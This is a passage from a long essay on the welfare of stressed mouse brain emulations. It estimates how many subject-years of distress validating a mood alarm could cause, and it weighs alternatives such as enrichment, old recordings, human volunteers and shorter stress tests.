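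Uncertainty about whether an emulation can feel reduces the expected harm, but not to zero. Bradley and Saad imagine a human emulation, Emma, whose makers repeatedly induce stress, anxiety and fear in her to shape her goals. They think it reasonable to give at least a 50% probability to Emma being conscious and having moral interests. They consider it unreasonable, on current evidence, to give less than a 1% probability to her interests being at least comparable to an ordinary human's.

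Emma, a brain emulation, has been compared to people in comas. If a patient is probably conscious, it is wrong to risk hurting them without adequate justification, even if they turn out to have felt nothing. Even a 1% risk of hurting Emma would be far above the risks that we let airlines and drink manufacturers impose on their customers.

Someone sure that only living tissue can feel could put the probability that an emulation feels distress below 1%. Bradley and Saad reply that biological views of consciousness are neither especially popular nor well supported. In a 2020 survey, about 50% of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned toward the view that future AI systems could be conscious, while about 22% rejected it or leaned against it. In a survey of consciousness scientists, 67% thought machines could be conscious and 12% thought they couldn't. These surveys weren't about brain emulations,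 and a minority can be right, but it is hard to justify being more than 99% sure of the biological view when so many specialists reject it.

Their figures don't transfer directly to a mouse. Emma thinks like a human adult, and in their story, advances in the science of consciousness strongly suggest that a perfect emulation would have experiences like the original's. A minimal mouse emulation without plasticity or neuromodulation would be much less likely to have a lasting low mood, even if it could feel something briefly. I think the chance that six weeks of stress would make it miserable is well below 50%, though I can't defend an exact figure.

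Even a small chance of suffering means more expected harm when there are more subjects. If a team stresses a thousand copies, a 1% chance that they can suffer produces the same expected harm as certain suffering in ten. The copies are built alike, though, so most likely either all thousand can suffer or none can.

A critic might object that if small chances of consciousness count, we will have to worry about spreadsheets. Most people would answer by setting a threshold below which a chance is too small to matter. Bradley and Saad mention a proposal by Jeff Sebo and Robert Long to extend moral consideration to an AI system once the probability that it is conscious reaches one in a thousand. A spreadsheet presumably falls short of that. The makers of a mouse emulation would have to defend their judgment about whether it does too, and they have an interest in the answer.

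Some reasons for restraint would hold even if emulations felt nothing. Sandberg argues that pinching the simulated tail of an emulated mouse expresses the same cruel impulse as pinching a real one. This is a fair objection to tormenting a virtual mouse for fun, but a weaker one to the work of a team that takes no pleasure in the stress and is trying to prevent worse suffering.

A team whose stress experiment failed because the copy had no dopamine system, or because its synapses couldn't change, would naturally add those features and try again. Each addition would make the experiment more informative, but also make it more likely that the copy could suffer.

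## How many distressed subjects, and for how long

A team that keeps adding to its emulation will want to know whether its mood alarm still works on each new version. A change to the dopamine system, for instance, might alter how a low mood affects behavior, so a score that indicated misery before the change might no longer do so. If the team checks the alarm by stressing copies, it will have to stress additional copies for each version.

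The harm adds up in subject-time, the total time that all the subjects live through, measured by their own experience and not by the clock on the wall. This example rests on assumed inputs:

| Input | Assumed value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Stressed copies per experiment | 64 | the number a medium-sized effect requires |
| Length of the stress | six weeks | a typical schedule for mice |
| Versions of the emulation | 50 | a guess, about one a week for a year |
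| Speed | 100 times real time | a guess |

Stressing 64 copies for six weeks each adds up to 384 subject-weeks, or about seven years. Repeating the experiment for 50 versions would bring the total to 19,200 subject-weeks, or about 370 years. Validating only five versions would cause about 37 years of stress. If the test had an effect size of 0.2, each version would need 400 stressed copies, and the total for 50 versions would be about 2,300 years.

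These totals are somewhat high because they count all six weeks as distress, including the hours a stressed mouse spends sleeping and eating. They matter only if the copies can suffer.

Running the emulations faster doesn't change how long they experience distress, but it makes the distress easier to miss. At 100 times real speed, a six-week run takes about ten hours, so the team could start it in the evening and find it finished in the morning. Mallien and colleagues had to cut their corticosterone treatment short after 18 days, a period that would pass in just over four hours at this speed. To check on the copies once per simulated day, someone would have to look every 14 minutes throughout the run.

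The cost of keeping mice limits how many a laboratory can stress, but Bostrom and Shulman say digital minds can be reproduced quickly, cheaply and potentially on an industrial scale. Running 64 copies side by side would still take roughly 100 terabytes of memory, at one or two terabytes each. The team could instead run them one after another on a single machine, which would take 27 days.

### Does faster suffering count for less?

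Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same computation in half the time produces the same amount of experience. On that view, the total is 370 years however fast the emulations run. In *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2023), Mogensen argues against measuring pain by how long it feels. If clock time were the right measure, the 50 experiments would total 3.7 years.

On one theory that Mogensen examines, time seems to slow down in a crisis because our thoughts speed up relative to the events around us. Mogensen argues that faster thoughts don't make the pain that accompanies them any worse. But a thought experiment persuades many people that a pain's felt duration must be what counts. Tiny probes record everything that happens in the nervous system of a woman named Simone, and after her death people use the recordings to simulate her life at different speeds. One simulation takes less than an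 hour and another takes decades. Both include the same experiences, so it seems that neither can contain more pain.

Mogensen replies that this argument assumes its conclusion. Calling the two lives indistinguishable requires matching each moment in one with a moment in the other. The lives differ greatly if we match them by the clock, and matching them by Simone's own sense of time already assumes that her sense of time is what counts. If we allowed any matching at all, a mind with almost no memory that feels a constant pain for one second would be indistinguishable from one that feels it for two, yet two seconds of pain is worse.

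This weakens the argument from Simone but does not show that clock time is the right measure, and Mogensen leaves open the possibility that neither kind of duration matters in itself. A program often runs slowly because the processor does other work between its steps. If a paused copy feels nothing, a copy paused after every step should not suffer more just because it takes longer to finish, but measuring by clock time implies that it does. Subject-time therefore seems the better measure for emulations, though the question is open.

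### Do identical copies count once?

Without randomness, copies that start from the same saved state and receive the same inputs stay identical throughout a run. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) argues that two brains in identical states have two experiences, a view he calls Duplication. He calls the opposing view, that they have only one, Unification.

One of Bostrom's arguments against Unification is ethical. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world. Bostrom finds it far-fetched that torturing someone would be less wrong because an exact copy of the victim's brain state existed somewhere else. He adds that if the universe is infinite, as it may well be, every possible human brain state exists somewhere, so Unification would imply that nobody can cause any new pain.

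Another argument against unification is that it would weaken evidence from observation. In an infinite universe, some deluded observers measure the cosmic background radiation at 3.1 degrees above absolute zero, even though its true temperature is 2.7. A reading of 2.7 is still good evidence because far more observers get 2.7 than 3.1. Unification counts each distinct experience once, however many observers have it, so the true reading would lose this advantage.

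The philosopher Arnold Zuboff defends Unification by imagining two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, receiving the same sensory inputs. Surgeons swap one small part at a time until all the matter has changed places. If you are one of these brains, no single swap moves you across the table, yet you end up on the other side. Zuboff concludes that you must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom answers that two separate but identical streams of experience could exist throughout the operation, however we describe the movement of the brains.

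Bostrom's ethical argument is open to a different objection. In a 2008 mailing-list discussion, a contributor who signed as Bruno called the step from the infinite universe to Duplication "wishful thinking". The objection is fair, since a view can have terrible consequences for ethics and still be true. But it doesn't weaken the argument from evidence, which makes Duplication the more plausible view.

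This dispute has only a limited effect on validation studies. Identical runs add no information, so the team has to make its 64 copies differ, for example by adding random noise or changing the order of the stressors. Their experiences then differ too, so both views count 64 distressed subjects. The views disagree about exact repeats, such as a rerun after the team loses its data or another laboratory's reproduction of the same run.

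Bostrom's account also helps decide what counts as a separate run. He imagines slicing a computer's wires lengthwise and inserting insulation. One computer becomes two when each half could respond independently to different inputs. Doubling every logic gate but merging the outputs before the next gate creates no second mind. A machine that doubles its gates this way to guard against errors would therefore be running one copy, while a data center that ran the whole emulation twice and compared the results at the end would be running two. Bostrom argues that in cases between these, the number of experiences can be a fraction.

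### Does deleting a run undo the harm?

After each experiment the team could delete the stressed copies and go back to the state it saved before the stress began. Chomanski quotes the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, who write that whoever runs a simulated world might "change the past by going back to a save point". The past would seem changed from inside the simulation, but the computer would still have run a distressed mouse for six simulated weeks, and if the copy could feel, it would have felt that distress.

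Forgetting doesn't make pain harmless. Mogensen concludes that two minutes of pain are worse than one even for a mind that can't remember anything from a second ago, although such a mind can't tell the difference. Likewise, surgery without an anesthetic would still have been painful if the surgeon erased the patient's memory afterward.

Deleting the copies at the end of the stress schedule would prevent aftereffects. If their low mood continued after the stress for as long as the stress had lasted, as it did in Hales and colleagues' rats, leaving all 64 running would double the total from 384 subject-weeks to 768.

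Sandberg told Live Science that death is usually bad because it may involve suffering and because it irreversibly stops a being's experience and identity. Restoring an emulation from a backup addresses the second problem, so Sandberg thinks that such "partial deaths" do not seem as bad. A backup doesn't undo suffering that has already happened. The article leaves open whether a human emulation may volunteer for a very painful experiment on the understanding that a backup will replace the suffering copy, but a mouse emulation can't volunteer.

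If researchers delete a stressed copy, they also lose the chance to make it up to that copy later. Bostrom and Shulman recommend permanently storing the final states of the most advanced AI systems, so that people could one day revive them and improve their existence. The same reasoning would favor keeping a stressed mouse emulation. But a saved copy in a low mood would also be convenient for testing alarms.

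### Saved distress as a benchmark

If the team saved all 64 copies at the end of the six weeks, anyone with a new alarm could load them, run them for a day and see whether the alarm went off. Each use would take 64 subject-days, or about nine subject-weeks, instead of the 384 subject-weeks needed to produce the low mood from scratch.

The saving shrinks as people reuse the files. After 42 uses, the copies would have spent as much time in distress as in the original experiment. If the set became a benchmark, a standard test that many groups run to compare their methods, a thousand uses would add about 175 years. The benchmark would reduce distress overall only if enough of those groups would otherwise have stressed copies of their own. The team might also lose control of the files. Sandberg, whom Chomanski quotes, warns that people could illicitly copy emulations without anyone being able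 to detect it.

A benchmark like this conflicts with Bostrom and Shulman's view that digital minds should spend the overwhelming portion of their subjective time above the point where experience turns from bad to good, and no time far below it. A copy loaded only to test alarms would spend all its time below that point, if it felt anything.

The files also wouldn't remove the need to validate new versions. They would hold the values for one version's neurons and synapses, so if a later version had new receptors, the team would have to guess the receptors' values or stress the new version.

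### Why the total could be much smaller

If an alarm only reads neural activity, the team could record one set of stressed runs and test any number of alarms on the recordings without causing new distress. Recordings wouldn't work for a behavioral test such as sugar preference, because the copy has to be running to choose a bottle.

The team might be tempted to rerun the copies anyway to save storage. If each of a mouse's 70 million neurons fires once a second on average and each firing takes five bytes to record, six weeks of one copy would fill about 1.3 petabytes, roughly a thousand times the memory that the model itself needs. Saving only the starting state and the inputs would take far less space, and the team could regenerate the recording whenever someone wanted it. But that would mean running the six weeks again, which, if Duplication is true, would cause the distress again.

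Sharing exact records could also cut repetition between laboratories. *Mapping the evolution of the forced swim test* (Brandwein, Leenaars and colleagues, 2026) covered 3,907 manuscripts on the test in rats up to the end of 2021. The team built a database of the setups and drugs used, partly to help others avoid duplicating experiments. Emulation researchers could go further and publish complete recordings for others to check. But an exact rerun would confirm only that the computers worked, and independent evidence would still require copies that differed.

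The best reason to expect less harm overall is that emulations might replace living animals. If there is a 10% chance that a copy can suffer as a mouse does, replacing one stressed mouse with one stressed copy cuts the expected distress by 90%. The gain disappears once the laboratory runs ten copies for every mouse it spares, and emulations are easy to copy.

### Comparison with laboratory animals

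The clearest published figures are for the forced swim test. According to the Home Office's *Annual Statistics of Scientific Procedures on Living Animals, Great Britain 2025* (2026), British laboratories reported 93 such procedures in 2025, down from 250 the year before. All were on mice and rated moderate. Of these, 53 were memory tests in a water maze, which can count as forced swimming because researchers may remove the platform that lets the mouse escape. The Home Office reports separately on the swim test but not on unpredictable stress or social defeat.

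Scientific American's *Let's Stop the Near-Drowning of Lab Animals*, an opinion piece against the forced swim test, counts at least 5,461 mice, 1,066 rats, 748 gerbils and 305 guinea pigs in swim studies published by four companies. In WHYY's *For decades, scientists have used the mouse forced swim test*, the pharmacologist Sarah Bailey, who still uses the test, describes it as a single six-minute procedure from which mice can recover. If the rats went through the two-day version, which takes a total of 20 minutes, and the other animals swam for six minutes, the 7,580 animals spent about 1,000 hours in the water. A six-week stress schedule would last 1,008 hours for a single copy.

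Subject-time doesn't account for intensity, and an hour of forced swimming is probably much worse than an hour on damp bedding. But even if it were 100 times worse, 100 stressed copies would match the total distress of all that swimming, and the 50 validations would use 3,200 stressed copies.

The number of subjects in the example looks modest compared with animal research. In 2025, British laboratories carried out about 17,000 experimental procedures that they assessed as severe, and 2.54 million procedures of all kinds, including breeding.

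Chronic stress in living animals is a closer comparison, though it requires a guess. If each of the 170 laboratories in Willner's survey of unpredictable stress had put 64 animals through six weeks of it just once, the animals' combined time under stress would be about 1,250 years, and many laboratories have probably done more. The 370 years in the example equal one such experiment at each of 50 laboratories. One emulation team could run those 370 years in three weeks if it had enough computers to run each set of 64 copies at the same time.

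## Validating mood tests without causing distress

None of those 370 years would be necessary if the team could check its alarm without stressing any copies. A mood alarm can go off while a copy is fine, or stay silent while a copy is miserable. To count false alarms, the team only has to run copies in good conditions and see how often the alarm sounds. Misses are harder to count because they only happen when a copy is in a low mood, which is why researchers induce low moods. Any substitute for this method must also give the team some information about misses.

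### Raising mood instead of lowering it

The team could start two copies from the same saved state, leave one in an ordinary simulated cage, and give the other tunnels, shelters and things to gnaw. If the second copy scores higher on the mood test, the score reflects some effect of the better conditions, and the team has made neither copy worse off.

*Environmental enrichment induces optimistic cognitive bias in rats* (Brydges, Leach and colleagues, 2011) tested the effect of better housing on 12 male rats that had grown up in plain cages. The rats learned to run through a tunnel lined with sandpaper to reach two bowls. For half of them, coarse paper meant that one bowl held white chocolate, and fine paper meant that the other held breakfast cereal, which rats like less. For the other half, the papers were reversed. The researchers then lined the tunnel with medium paper and noted which bowl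 each rat dug in first. Six rats then spent a week in a bigger cage with tubes, houses and wooden blocks, after which they dug for chocolate more often than before. The other six moved to another plain cage and showed no such increase.

The researchers trained the rats without punishment because they worried that daily punishments would harm the rats' mood. But each group of six shared a cage, so the experiment compared one enriched cage with one plain cage. Brydges and colleagues concede that this amounts to a sample of one. Fighting in the plain cage that week, for example, might have produced the same result.

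*The influence of regularly changing enrichment on the cognitive judgement bias* (Groneberg, Hoppe and colleagues, 2025) compared good housing with better housing. All 21 rats lived in large cages with shelters, tunnels and things to climb on. For 11 of them, the researchers swapped these items twice a week for about five months before training began. Those rats chose the larger reward more often on the middle grade of sandpaper, but not on the two other unfamiliar grades. The swapping by itself explained about 1% of the variation in the rats' choices, while the grade of sandpaper explained 56%. The experimenter also knew which group each rat was in, and the 21 rats lived in only six cages.

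In *Happy hamsters?*, Bethell and Koyama (2015) trained 30 hamsters to expect sugar water from a drinking spout at one end of a wall and bitter quinine from a spout at the other. They then offered an empty spout at three places in between. The hamsters approached it more often while they had extra enrichment, except at the middle, most ambiguous position. In the rats, the effect had appeared only at the middle cue. Nguyen and colleagues summarize the hamster results differently, saying that enriched hamsters went more often to the two trained spouts, including the quinine one, but no more often to the places in between. If they are right, the enriched hamsters were more active rather than more hopeful.

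Other studies of better housing detected no effect. In *Once an Optimist, Always an Optimist?*, Bračić, Bohn and colleagues gave half their mice an hour in a playground every working day and detected no change in the mice's judgments. Groneberg and colleagues cite similar results in zebrafish, grizzly bears and one study of pigs. Tickling may also improve rats' mood. A 2014 review by Hales and colleagues describes an experiment in which rats expected rewards more often after researchers tickled them. The rats gave high-pitched calls that some scientists compare to laughter.

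Better conditions therefore probably make some animals' judgments more positive, but the effect is small and hard to reproduce. Emulations would make the experiment better controlled, because two copies of one saved brain have no differences in upbringing and each can have its own cage. Researchers also wouldn't have to take the enrichment away afterward. Bethell and Koyama cite a study in which pigs that had lived in better housing reacted more negatively to bare pens later.

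Even a score that rises reliably with better housing might fail on low moods. A thermometer filled with water works well between 10 and 40 °C, but its reading rises near freezing because water expands as it cools below 4 °C. A low mood may not simply be a good mood in reverse. Hales and colleagues describe rats in a drug-induced state resembling stress that pressed less often for food but no more often to avoid a shock. Rats bred to be prone to helplessness pressed less for food and more to avoid a shock. An alarm checked only against rising expectations of food might miss a mood that consists mostly of expecting something bad.

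The enrichment studies may already include some low moods. Before the move, both groups of Brydges and colleagues' rats usually chose the cereal bowl when the paper was ambiguous, and the researchers suggest that standard cages may not keep rats in good mental health. If so, the better cage raised a low mood to a normal one, which is the range that matters for an alarm. But then the copies in the ordinary simulated cage would also be in a low mood, and the method would involve distress. Groneberg and colleagues avoided that problem by housing every rat well, so we can learn little about low moods from their results.

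### Differences that arise anyway

Moods also vary without induced stress, so the team could run many unstressed copies through different simulated lives, give each copy several mood tests, and check whether copies that score low on one test also score low on the others. The team would need about 85 copies for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between two tests. Detecting a weaker correlation would take more computing, but the team still wouldn't need to induce distress.

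Bračić and colleagues tested the same mice four times over seven weeks and found that their optimism was moderately repeatable, meaning that a mouse that was more optimistic than the others in one test tended to be so again in the next. That is encouraging, because a score that varied at random could not measure anything lasting. But a difference that persists for seven weeks may be temperament rather than mood, and an alarm that flagged naturally cautious emulations would give false alarms for as long as they ran. Nguyen and colleagues report that healthy rats with pessimistic scores made more correct choices than optimistic ones when the tones were unambiguous. They also report that some untreated rats switched between optimism and pessimism from one day to another, which is too fast for temperament and perhaps for mood.

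Natural differences sometimes coincide with signs of poor welfare. Some caged starlings keep repeating the same pointless movements, which researchers often take as a sign of inadequate housing. In a study that Bethell and Koyama cite, those birds were more pessimistic than the others.

Mood tests can agree with each other for reasons unrelated to mood. Quante et al. (2025) point out that individual differences may reflect how strongly an animal responds to the reward or punishment in the test. For example, a copy that especially likes sugar would work harder for sugar pellets and also drink more sugar water, so tests based on these two behaviors would agree.

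The tests themselves can also cause some discomfort. Bračić's and Groneberg's teams both kept their animals slightly hungry, at 90 to 95% of normal weight, so that they would work for food. Other versions use electric shocks, which Bethell and Koyama consider unsuitable for assessing welfare, both for ethical reasons and because fear distorts the results.

The main limitation is that copies in good conditions may never become very unhappy. The lowest-scoring of 85 comfortable copies might only be bored, so the team would still not know how its alarm responds to misery.

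### Recordings from animals that researchers have already stressed

Laboratories have stressed rodents for decades, and some have recorded the animals' brain activity. The team could train a program to distinguish recordings of stressed mice from those of unstressed mice, find the corresponding neurons in its emulation, and apply the program to their activity.

Brain scans of people give some reason to expect that depression has a recognizable pattern of brain activity. Hales and colleagues list studies in which depressed people had a stronger response to negative faces in the amygdala and a weaker response to negative feedback in part of the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain. They also say the circuits involved are similar across species. The researchers didn't make anyone depressed, but their studies compare group averages in regions containing millions of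 neurons, so they don't show that a program could recognize the mood of one mouse.

A program trained to identify stressed mice will use any difference between their recordings and those of unstressed mice, including effects of weight loss or bite wounds. The team could guard against this by training the program on mice from social defeat experiments and testing it on mice that another laboratory had put through unpredictable stress, where bites could not explain a success. This check would need no new animals, but some of the stressed mice would have resisted the stress, so some training examples would be mislabeled.

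Transferring the pattern to an emulation would be harder. The largest recordings from living mice cover the cortex, so they would miss any signs of low mood in deeper regions. An emulation without serotonin would lack any pattern that depends on it. The team would also have only unstressed copies to test the program on. If the program detected nothing, it might be working correctly or be useless. If it detected the pattern, either the copy was unhappy or the pattern meant something different in software. The team could write the pattern into a copy's neurons to see whether the program detected it, but if a low mood consists of that pattern, this would be another way of inducing one.

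Using existing recordings of stressed mice also means benefiting from past harm. Refusing the data would not help those mice, and it might lead someone to stress more animals to learn the same thing. A better objection is that demand for such recordings gives laboratories a reason to make more of them. Accepting only recordings made before a set date would remove most of that incentive, but it would leave the team with older and sparser data. The United States adopted a similar rule in 2001, when it agreed to fund research on embryonic stem cell lines that already existed but not on new ones.

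### Matching the living brain in ordinary conditions

The Carboncopies Foundation illustrates emulation with the Commodore 64, a 1980s home computer. A program that reproduces the machine's instructions and timing can run the original software unmodified. If a mouse emulation were equally faithful, a mood test that works on mice should work on the emulation too, and the team would not need to stress the emulation to validate the test.

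The foundation wants its comparison of internal activity to include times when the animal isn't performing a task. For a mouse, that would mean comparing the emulation with a living animal while both sleep, explore, eat and rest. Changes of state, such as from hungry to full or from awake to asleep, would be the most useful to compare for mood, because neuromodulators help drive these changes and are also involved in mood. The foundation says the field has not yet agreed on a full list of criteria for success.

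Nobody has used this method to validate a mood test, and it could fail in the way computer emulators sometimes do. A Commodore emulator might run a hundred games correctly and crash on one that relies on a quirk of the original chip. Similarly, a mouse emulation could match a real mouse through weeks of ordinary life and still respond wrongly to stress, because ordinary life rarely activates some of the receptors that stress hormones act on.

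A mood test would also work no better on a perfect emulation than on the original animal. Judgment bias tests, for example, barely distinguish stressed from unstressed animals on average. And the evidence that a mood test works on mice comes largely from experiments that stressed mice, so this approach relies on past harm too.

### Access, Monitor, Prevent

In 2022 the philosophers Saad and Bradley proposed a strategy called Access, Monitor, Prevent for preventing suffering in digital minds. It allows people to create an advanced digital mind only if they can tell roughly what it experiences. They must then monitor its internal states and keep it out of any state that accompanies suffering in humans.

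Access comes from comparing the digital mind with a person. It must be possible in principle to turn a normally functioning person into the digital mind through small replacements, without changing how the parts affect one another. Nobody has to carry out the replacements, but the laws of nature must allow them. The argument that the two minds then have similar experiences builds on Chalmers's thought experiment with the switch:

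1. Suppose the digital mind at the end of the series has a very different experience from the person at the start.
2. Each replacement changes at most a tenth of the system, so the series can be as short as ten steps. Somewhere in it, two neighboring versions must then have noticeably different experiences.
3. Switching a subject back and forth between those two versions would recreate Chalmers's case, in which a tomato keeps changing color and a rational person, implausibly, never notices.
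4. So the digital mind's experience, if it has any, is probably similar to the person's.

If the argument works, a team doesn't have to make a human emulation miserable to learn the signs of its suffering. The team can learn them from people, who can report suffering, and watch for the same signs in the emulation. Saad and Bradley also mention a stricter rule, which would allow only states that clearly involve no suffering. That would give some protection against suffering whose signs nobody has discovered yet.

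The argument rules out only large differences in experience. Saad and Bradley acknowledge that it would fail for slight ones, because a rational person might well miss them. This limit matters more for moods than for colors, since a low mood can be faint at any given moment.

The argument also covers only digital minds that resemble human ones, and the two philosophers leave other animals for future work. Step 3 is much weaker for a mouse, because nobody would expect a mouse to report that its experience keeps changing. Nobody knows what the mouse was feeling to begin with, either. The argument would not cover a minimal emulation that left out neuromodulation, because its parts would not affect one another as they do in the brain. For the same reason, the team couldn't remove the circuits responsible for pain and still rely on the argument.

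Bradley and Saad identify two further problems in their discussion of Emma. During training, she would spend much of her time in states outside the normal human range, where the human signs of suffering might not apply. Her makers would also have an incentive to prevent the appearance of suffering rather than the suffering itself. A team adjusting a mood alarm would have the same incentive, since the easiest way to make the alarm go off less often is to make it less sensitive.

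### Circuits too small to suffer

The team could choose to run only part of the brain. The Carboncopies Foundation's examples of emulation include a pathway in the hippocampus from region CA3 to region CA1. The team could give this circuit the signals and hormone levels it would receive in a stressed mouse, then check whether the part of the alarm that reads the circuit responds.

Testing an emulated piece of hippocampus can show that some components work, but not that a mood test detects mood, because the piece has no mood to detect. The method is also no use for behavioral tests, such as those that require choosing between two bottles, and the piece may respond differently once it is connected to the rest of the brain. Still, the method could expose a broken component before researchers run a whole brain, which might prevent some pointless stress experiments.

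Nobody knows how small a circuit must be to be safe. A mouse's hippocampus has more neurons than a fruit fly's entire brain, so anyone who worries about emulated flies can't dismiss an emulated hippocampus as too small. As another precaution, Saad and Bradley suggest leaving out features that leading theories treat as necessary for consciousness, such as a global workspace, which makes information available throughout the mind. They would do this from the start, because taking consciousness away from a mind that already has it might harm it much as death would.

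### People who can report their mood

Some human volunteers will already be in a low mood, so researchers don't have to cause one. Pessimistic judgments are linked to anxiety in people, and Hales and colleagues list a study of healthy volunteers in which more pessimistic judgments also went with more rumination, the habit of dwelling on one's troubles. Sabherwal and colleagues found ten tests that have similar versions for people and rodents. In one, people decide whether a cartoon face has a long or short mouth, and correct answers about one kind of mouth are rewarded three times as often. People gradually come to favor the answer that is rewarded more often, but depressed people do so less. Rodents and monkeys also develop this preference in versions that use food.

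Another of these tests shows how badly scores can transfer between species. The subject chooses between two pictures, the better of which wins 80% of the time, and researchers measure how often the subject switches after the better picture loses. Healthy people switch about 10% of the time, depressed people about 30%, and ordinary rats 50 to 60%. A team therefore could not use the human score for depression as the alarm threshold for a mouse emulation, because even an ordinary rat would exceed it.

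Even in people, test scores may not match mood. According to Hales and colleagues, negative biases tend to persist after a patient's depression has lifted, and a single dose of an antidepressant can make people process emotional information more positively without changing how they say they feel. The sugar preference and forced swim tests have no direct human counterpart, so volunteers can't help validate them.

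Volunteers would be most useful for an emulation of a human brain, especially if it were a copy of one of them. That volunteer could take the test repeatedly over a year, in good weeks and bad, and the team could check whether the emulation's scores stayed within the range of the volunteer's good weeks. For a mouse emulation, the evidence from volunteers would have to generalize twice, from people to mice and from mice to software.

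### Comparing the methods

The methods have different weaknesses, so a test that passes several of them deserves more trust than a test that passes only one. It would make sense for the team to start with isolated circuits and old recordings, which it could use to reject a bad test before running a whole-brain emulation. It could then compare the emulation with living mice in ordinary conditions and improve some copies' surroundings. These steps would give the team a good estimate of the false alarm rate, but it would still not know how often the test missed a deep, lasting low mood in a detailed copy.

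| Method | What it validates | Distress it causes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better housing | scores rise as conditions improve | none if the comparison copies also live well | may not hold for low moods |
| Natural differences | separate mood measures agree | none beyond the tests themselves | differences may reflect temperament or appetite |
| Old recordings | a neural pattern distinguishes stressed from unstressed animals | no new distress | the pattern may not transfer to an emulation |
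| Matching activity | the emulation works like the living brain in ordinary conditions | little or none | responses to stress remain unchecked |
| Access, Monitor, Prevent | human signs of suffering apply to a human emulation | none | does not cover mice or slight differences in experience |
| Isolated circuits | parts of an alarm that reads neural activity | probably none | a circuit has no mood to detect |
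| Human volunteers | scores follow the moods that people report | little | people and rodents score differently |

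## Making induced distress milder, shorter and rarer

If these methods left the team too unsure whether its alarm worked, it might decide to distress some copies after all. It could still make the distress milder and shorter, and distress fewer copies.

### Hours instead of weeks

Researchers at the University of Bristol developed the affective bias test for rats. It measures whether an animal's state on the day it learns something affects how much it values that thing later. *Further validation of the affective bias test* (Hinchcliffe, Stuart and colleagues, 2017) describes the procedure.

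A rat first learns to dig in a bowl of sawdust for a food pellet. Then, in one session a day for four days, it chooses between two bowls with different fillings, only one of which hides a pellet, until it has chosen correctly six times in a row. The rewarded filling might be felt on two of the days and shredded dishcloth on the other two. The pellet is always the same, but the rat gets a drug or a stressful experience before each felt session, and a dummy injection or no special treatment before each dishcloth session. On the fifth day the researchers offer felt and dishcloth side by side and count how often the rat digs in each. They hide pellets in both at random, so the rat keeps digging without learning which is better. A rat that avoids the felt seems to remember the food it found there as less rewarding.

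In the stressful version, the rats spent ten minutes in a restraint tube before the session and about eight hours alone in a bare cage after it. Both males and females later avoided the filling from those days. Injections of the stress hormone corticosterone had the same effect. So did FG 7142, the anxiety-causing drug Hales and colleagues used, though only the males received it. The antidepressant venlafaxine and a day of play with other rats had the opposite effect. None of the treatments changed how quickly the rats learned or how promptly they dug, so drowsiness and confusion are unlikely explanations.

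Each rat spent 20 minutes in the tube and about 16 hours alone, compared with six weeks on a typical stress schedule. The effect size for stress was 1.78 in males and 2.14 in females, while the drug studies of judgment bias that Neville and colleagues pooled averaged 0.24. The figures aren't equivalent, because Hinchcliffe and colleagues compared each rat with itself, which removes the differences between rats. But an experiment with effects as large as theirs needs only about half a dozen animals.

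Nearly all of this evidence comes from the laboratory that invented the test. The effect size for FG 7142 was 1.60 in one strain of rat and 0.62 in another. The human version is a different task, which doesn't test whether a bad day spoils the memory of a reward. According to Sabherwal and colleagues, people respond to happy words while ignoring sad ones, or the reverse, and depressed people do worse when the happy words are the targets.

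The emulation team's biggest doubt is whether a test that detects the effect of a state lasting hours can serve as an alarm for low mood lasting days or weeks. Hinchcliffe and colleagues argue that the treatments that bias rats after one dose are the ones that raise the risk of depression over time. Corticosterone and rimonabant, a weight-loss drug with psychiatric side effects, both fit this pattern. This is suggestive, but the alarm could still miss a low mood that lasts for weeks.

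A drug challenge is shorter than weeks of stress but not necessarily milder. Hales and colleagues mention in their 2014 review that the drug FG 7142 caused severe anxiety in people. However, researchers can control the dose, and the effect wears off.

In an emulation, a drug challenge would be a temporary change to the model. FG 7142 weakens the brain's main inhibitory signal, which tranquilizers such as diazepam strengthen. The team could therefore imitate FG 7142 by weakening the inhibitory synapses slightly for a simulated hour and then restoring them. Even a minimal emulation has inhibitory synapses, but it may have nothing for corticosterone to act on. Weakening the synapses everywhere might disrupt the copy's brain activity without making it anxious, so the team would have to compare the result with recordings from animals given the drug.

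### Rewards instead of punishments

The way researchers measure mood can also cause distress. Hales and colleagues compared rats trained to press levers for food or to avoid a foot shock with rats trained to choose between a large and a small reward. The first group leaned toward pessimism even without treatment, while the second was neutral at the middle tone. The researchers suggest the risk of shock may have stressed the first group.

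A reward-only test also lets researchers check that a subject can do the task before they distress any subjects. *Differences in how NMDA antagonists modulate negative affective biases in male rats* (2026) first confirmed that its trained rats came to prefer a filling that had been paired with a larger reward during learning. If an emulated mouse did not develop that preference, researchers would know that it could not take the test and would have no reason to stress it.

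### Refining the forced swim

The Animals in Science Committee recommended that researchers who still use the forced swim test find the water temperature that minimizes the risk of hypothermia while still giving usable results, and change the water between animals. It said they should justify the length of the swim, keep it as short as reliable measurement allows, and explain how they will monitor the animals during the test and care for them afterward. The committee would also like researchers to avoid picking mice up by the tail when putting them in the water.

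According to one of the British licenses the committee reviewed, mice typically swam for two minutes or less. The committee thought two minutes would be enough to study the response to stress, but a stable measure of floating usually takes longer. A shorter swim can therefore make the score less reliable and require more animals. The committee asks researchers to weigh less distress for each animal against using fewer animals.

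Milder stress can increase total suffering, because smaller effects take more animals to detect. Suppose halving the stress halves both each animal's suffering and the effect on its score. Detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many animals, each suffering half as much, so total suffering doubles. Someone who cares most about the worst-off animal might still prefer the milder experiment. But it would be better to avoid the choice by getting more information from each distressed subject.

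### Two copies from one saved state

The team could start two runs from one saved state, as in the comparison of better and ordinary housing, but stress only one. Because the two runs share a brain and a past, their scores should be correlated, which can greatly reduce the number of copies the team has to distress.

Suppose the team does this with many saved states, taken from copies that have lived different simulated lives. If scores are measured in standard deviations and the two scores in a pair have correlation *ρ*, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √(2(1 − *ρ*)). If *ρ* is 0.9, that is about 0.45, so an effect of 0.5 is 1.1 times as large as the variation that could hide it. With unrelated subjects, it would be only 0.35 times as large.

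The number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting an effect *d* is roughly 15.7 × (1 − *ρ*)/*d*², which is the earlier formula multiplied by 1 − *ρ*. For an effect of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.9, that gives 6.3. The formula slightly underestimates the number needed in such small samples, and a more exact calculation gives nine pairs.

| Correlation within pairs | Pairs needed for an effect of 0.5 | Pairs needed for an effect of 0.2 |
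|---|---|---|
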